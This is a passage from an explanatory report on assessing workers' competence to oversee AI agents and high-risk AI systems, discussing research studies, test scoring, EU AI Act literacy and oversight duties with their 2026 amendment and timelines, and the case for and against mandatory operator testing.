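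Verí describes a study by Christopher Bogart and colleagues in which a realistic task for US Navy robotics trainees revealed more about their practical AI skills than general tests did. The task suited that course, so other employers couldn't use it without adapting it. Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. Such interviews can help researchers decide what to test, but not how to score it.

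The gap may be smaller than it appears, because Verí's search was not exhaustive, one person classified what each test covered, and some tests cover a few of the decisions. Researchers also don't know whether these decisions depend on one ability or several. For example, someone could be careful with permissions but poor at recovering from errors.

If researchers score a test by adding up the marks, good answers elsewhere can make up for giving an agent dangerous access. Verí suggests that a test could instead require people to pass each essential part. But good operators will then sometimes fail. Someone who makes each of the seven decisions correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, has about a 30% chance of getting at least one wrong.

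### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties on AI literacy and human oversight. Under the Act, "providers" are companies that develop AI systems and "deployers" are companies that use them. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), the EU was the first jurisdiction to introduce a literacy duty covering the whole economy.

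Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, weakened this requirement. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on small ones.

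The European Commission's *Article 14* is more demanding but covers only high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", detect unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

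The July amendment left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit several requirements, including the oversight rules in Article 14, where other EU product laws give at least equal protection.

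#### Does anyone have to take a test?

Neither Article 4 nor Article 14 prescribes a test for staff. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the Commission's answer that Article 4 does not require measuring employees' knowledge of AI. The Commission also said that companies don't need a certificate and can keep an internal record of training, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*. These answers predate the July amendment, which weakened the duty further.

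A company can record that its staff attended a course without having to show that they learned anything, but it can't assume that the record is enough to prove compliance. Velasco and colleagues report that the Commission doesn't treat completing any particular course as sufficient evidence.

For high-risk systems, enforcement is harder because the law refers to what people understand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a manual describes automation bias, but not that a busy operator will resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it's used can cause the bias. For example, a bank's operators might have an excellent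 manual but only a minute to review each application.

### Should testing be mandatory?

The case for mandatory testing is strongest for people who oversee high-risk systems. Someone wrongly rejected by a bank's AI system can't choose a more competent operator and may never learn that the system failed. Training records are weak evidence of competence, since the doctors misled by ChatGPT had all completed their course. Deployers already have to choose competent overseers, so a test would mainly check whether they had. Airline pilots already take tests like this, regularly having to show in a simulator that they can handle emergencies.

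Aviation examiners have decades of experience testing pilots and know which emergencies to include. AI testing lacks that experience, and nobody has yet validated a test of the full range of decisions involved in supervising an AI agent. A poor test could be worse than none if managers treated a pass as proof that oversight worked. Velasco and colleagues warn that certificates introduced now could become a "box-ticking exercise" and lend credibility to untested courses.

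Pass marks would be hard to justify even with a good test. Suppose operators pass if they catch at least four of five simulated failures. Someone who catches 90% of failures in the long run will pass about 92% of the time, but someone who catches only 70% will still pass about 53% of the time. A longer test would separate them better, but it would cost more, and small companies find the existing rules burdensome.

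A mandatory test could also shift blame onto operators. If a bank's dashboard hides the information needed to spot a fault, most operators will fail the test, and more training may not help. Regulators would need to look at the whole group's results before concluding that any individual was incompetent. If nearly everyone fails, the bank may need to redesign its system.

Velasco and colleagues propose a compromise. All staff would receive basic training, people who use AI in their jobs would learn how their particular systems fail, and only overseers of high-risk systems would need a documented assessment of their competence. Companies would review that assessment at least once a year and whenever the system changed. No one would receive a certificate until researchers had a validated way to measure learning.

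Testing operators on simulated failures of the bank's own system seems better than a general exam or a record of attendance. The bank would learn more about its operators this way than by asking them how neural networks work. It could first use the results to improve its training and dashboard, and use them to decide who can do the job only once it knows how well scores predict performance at work.
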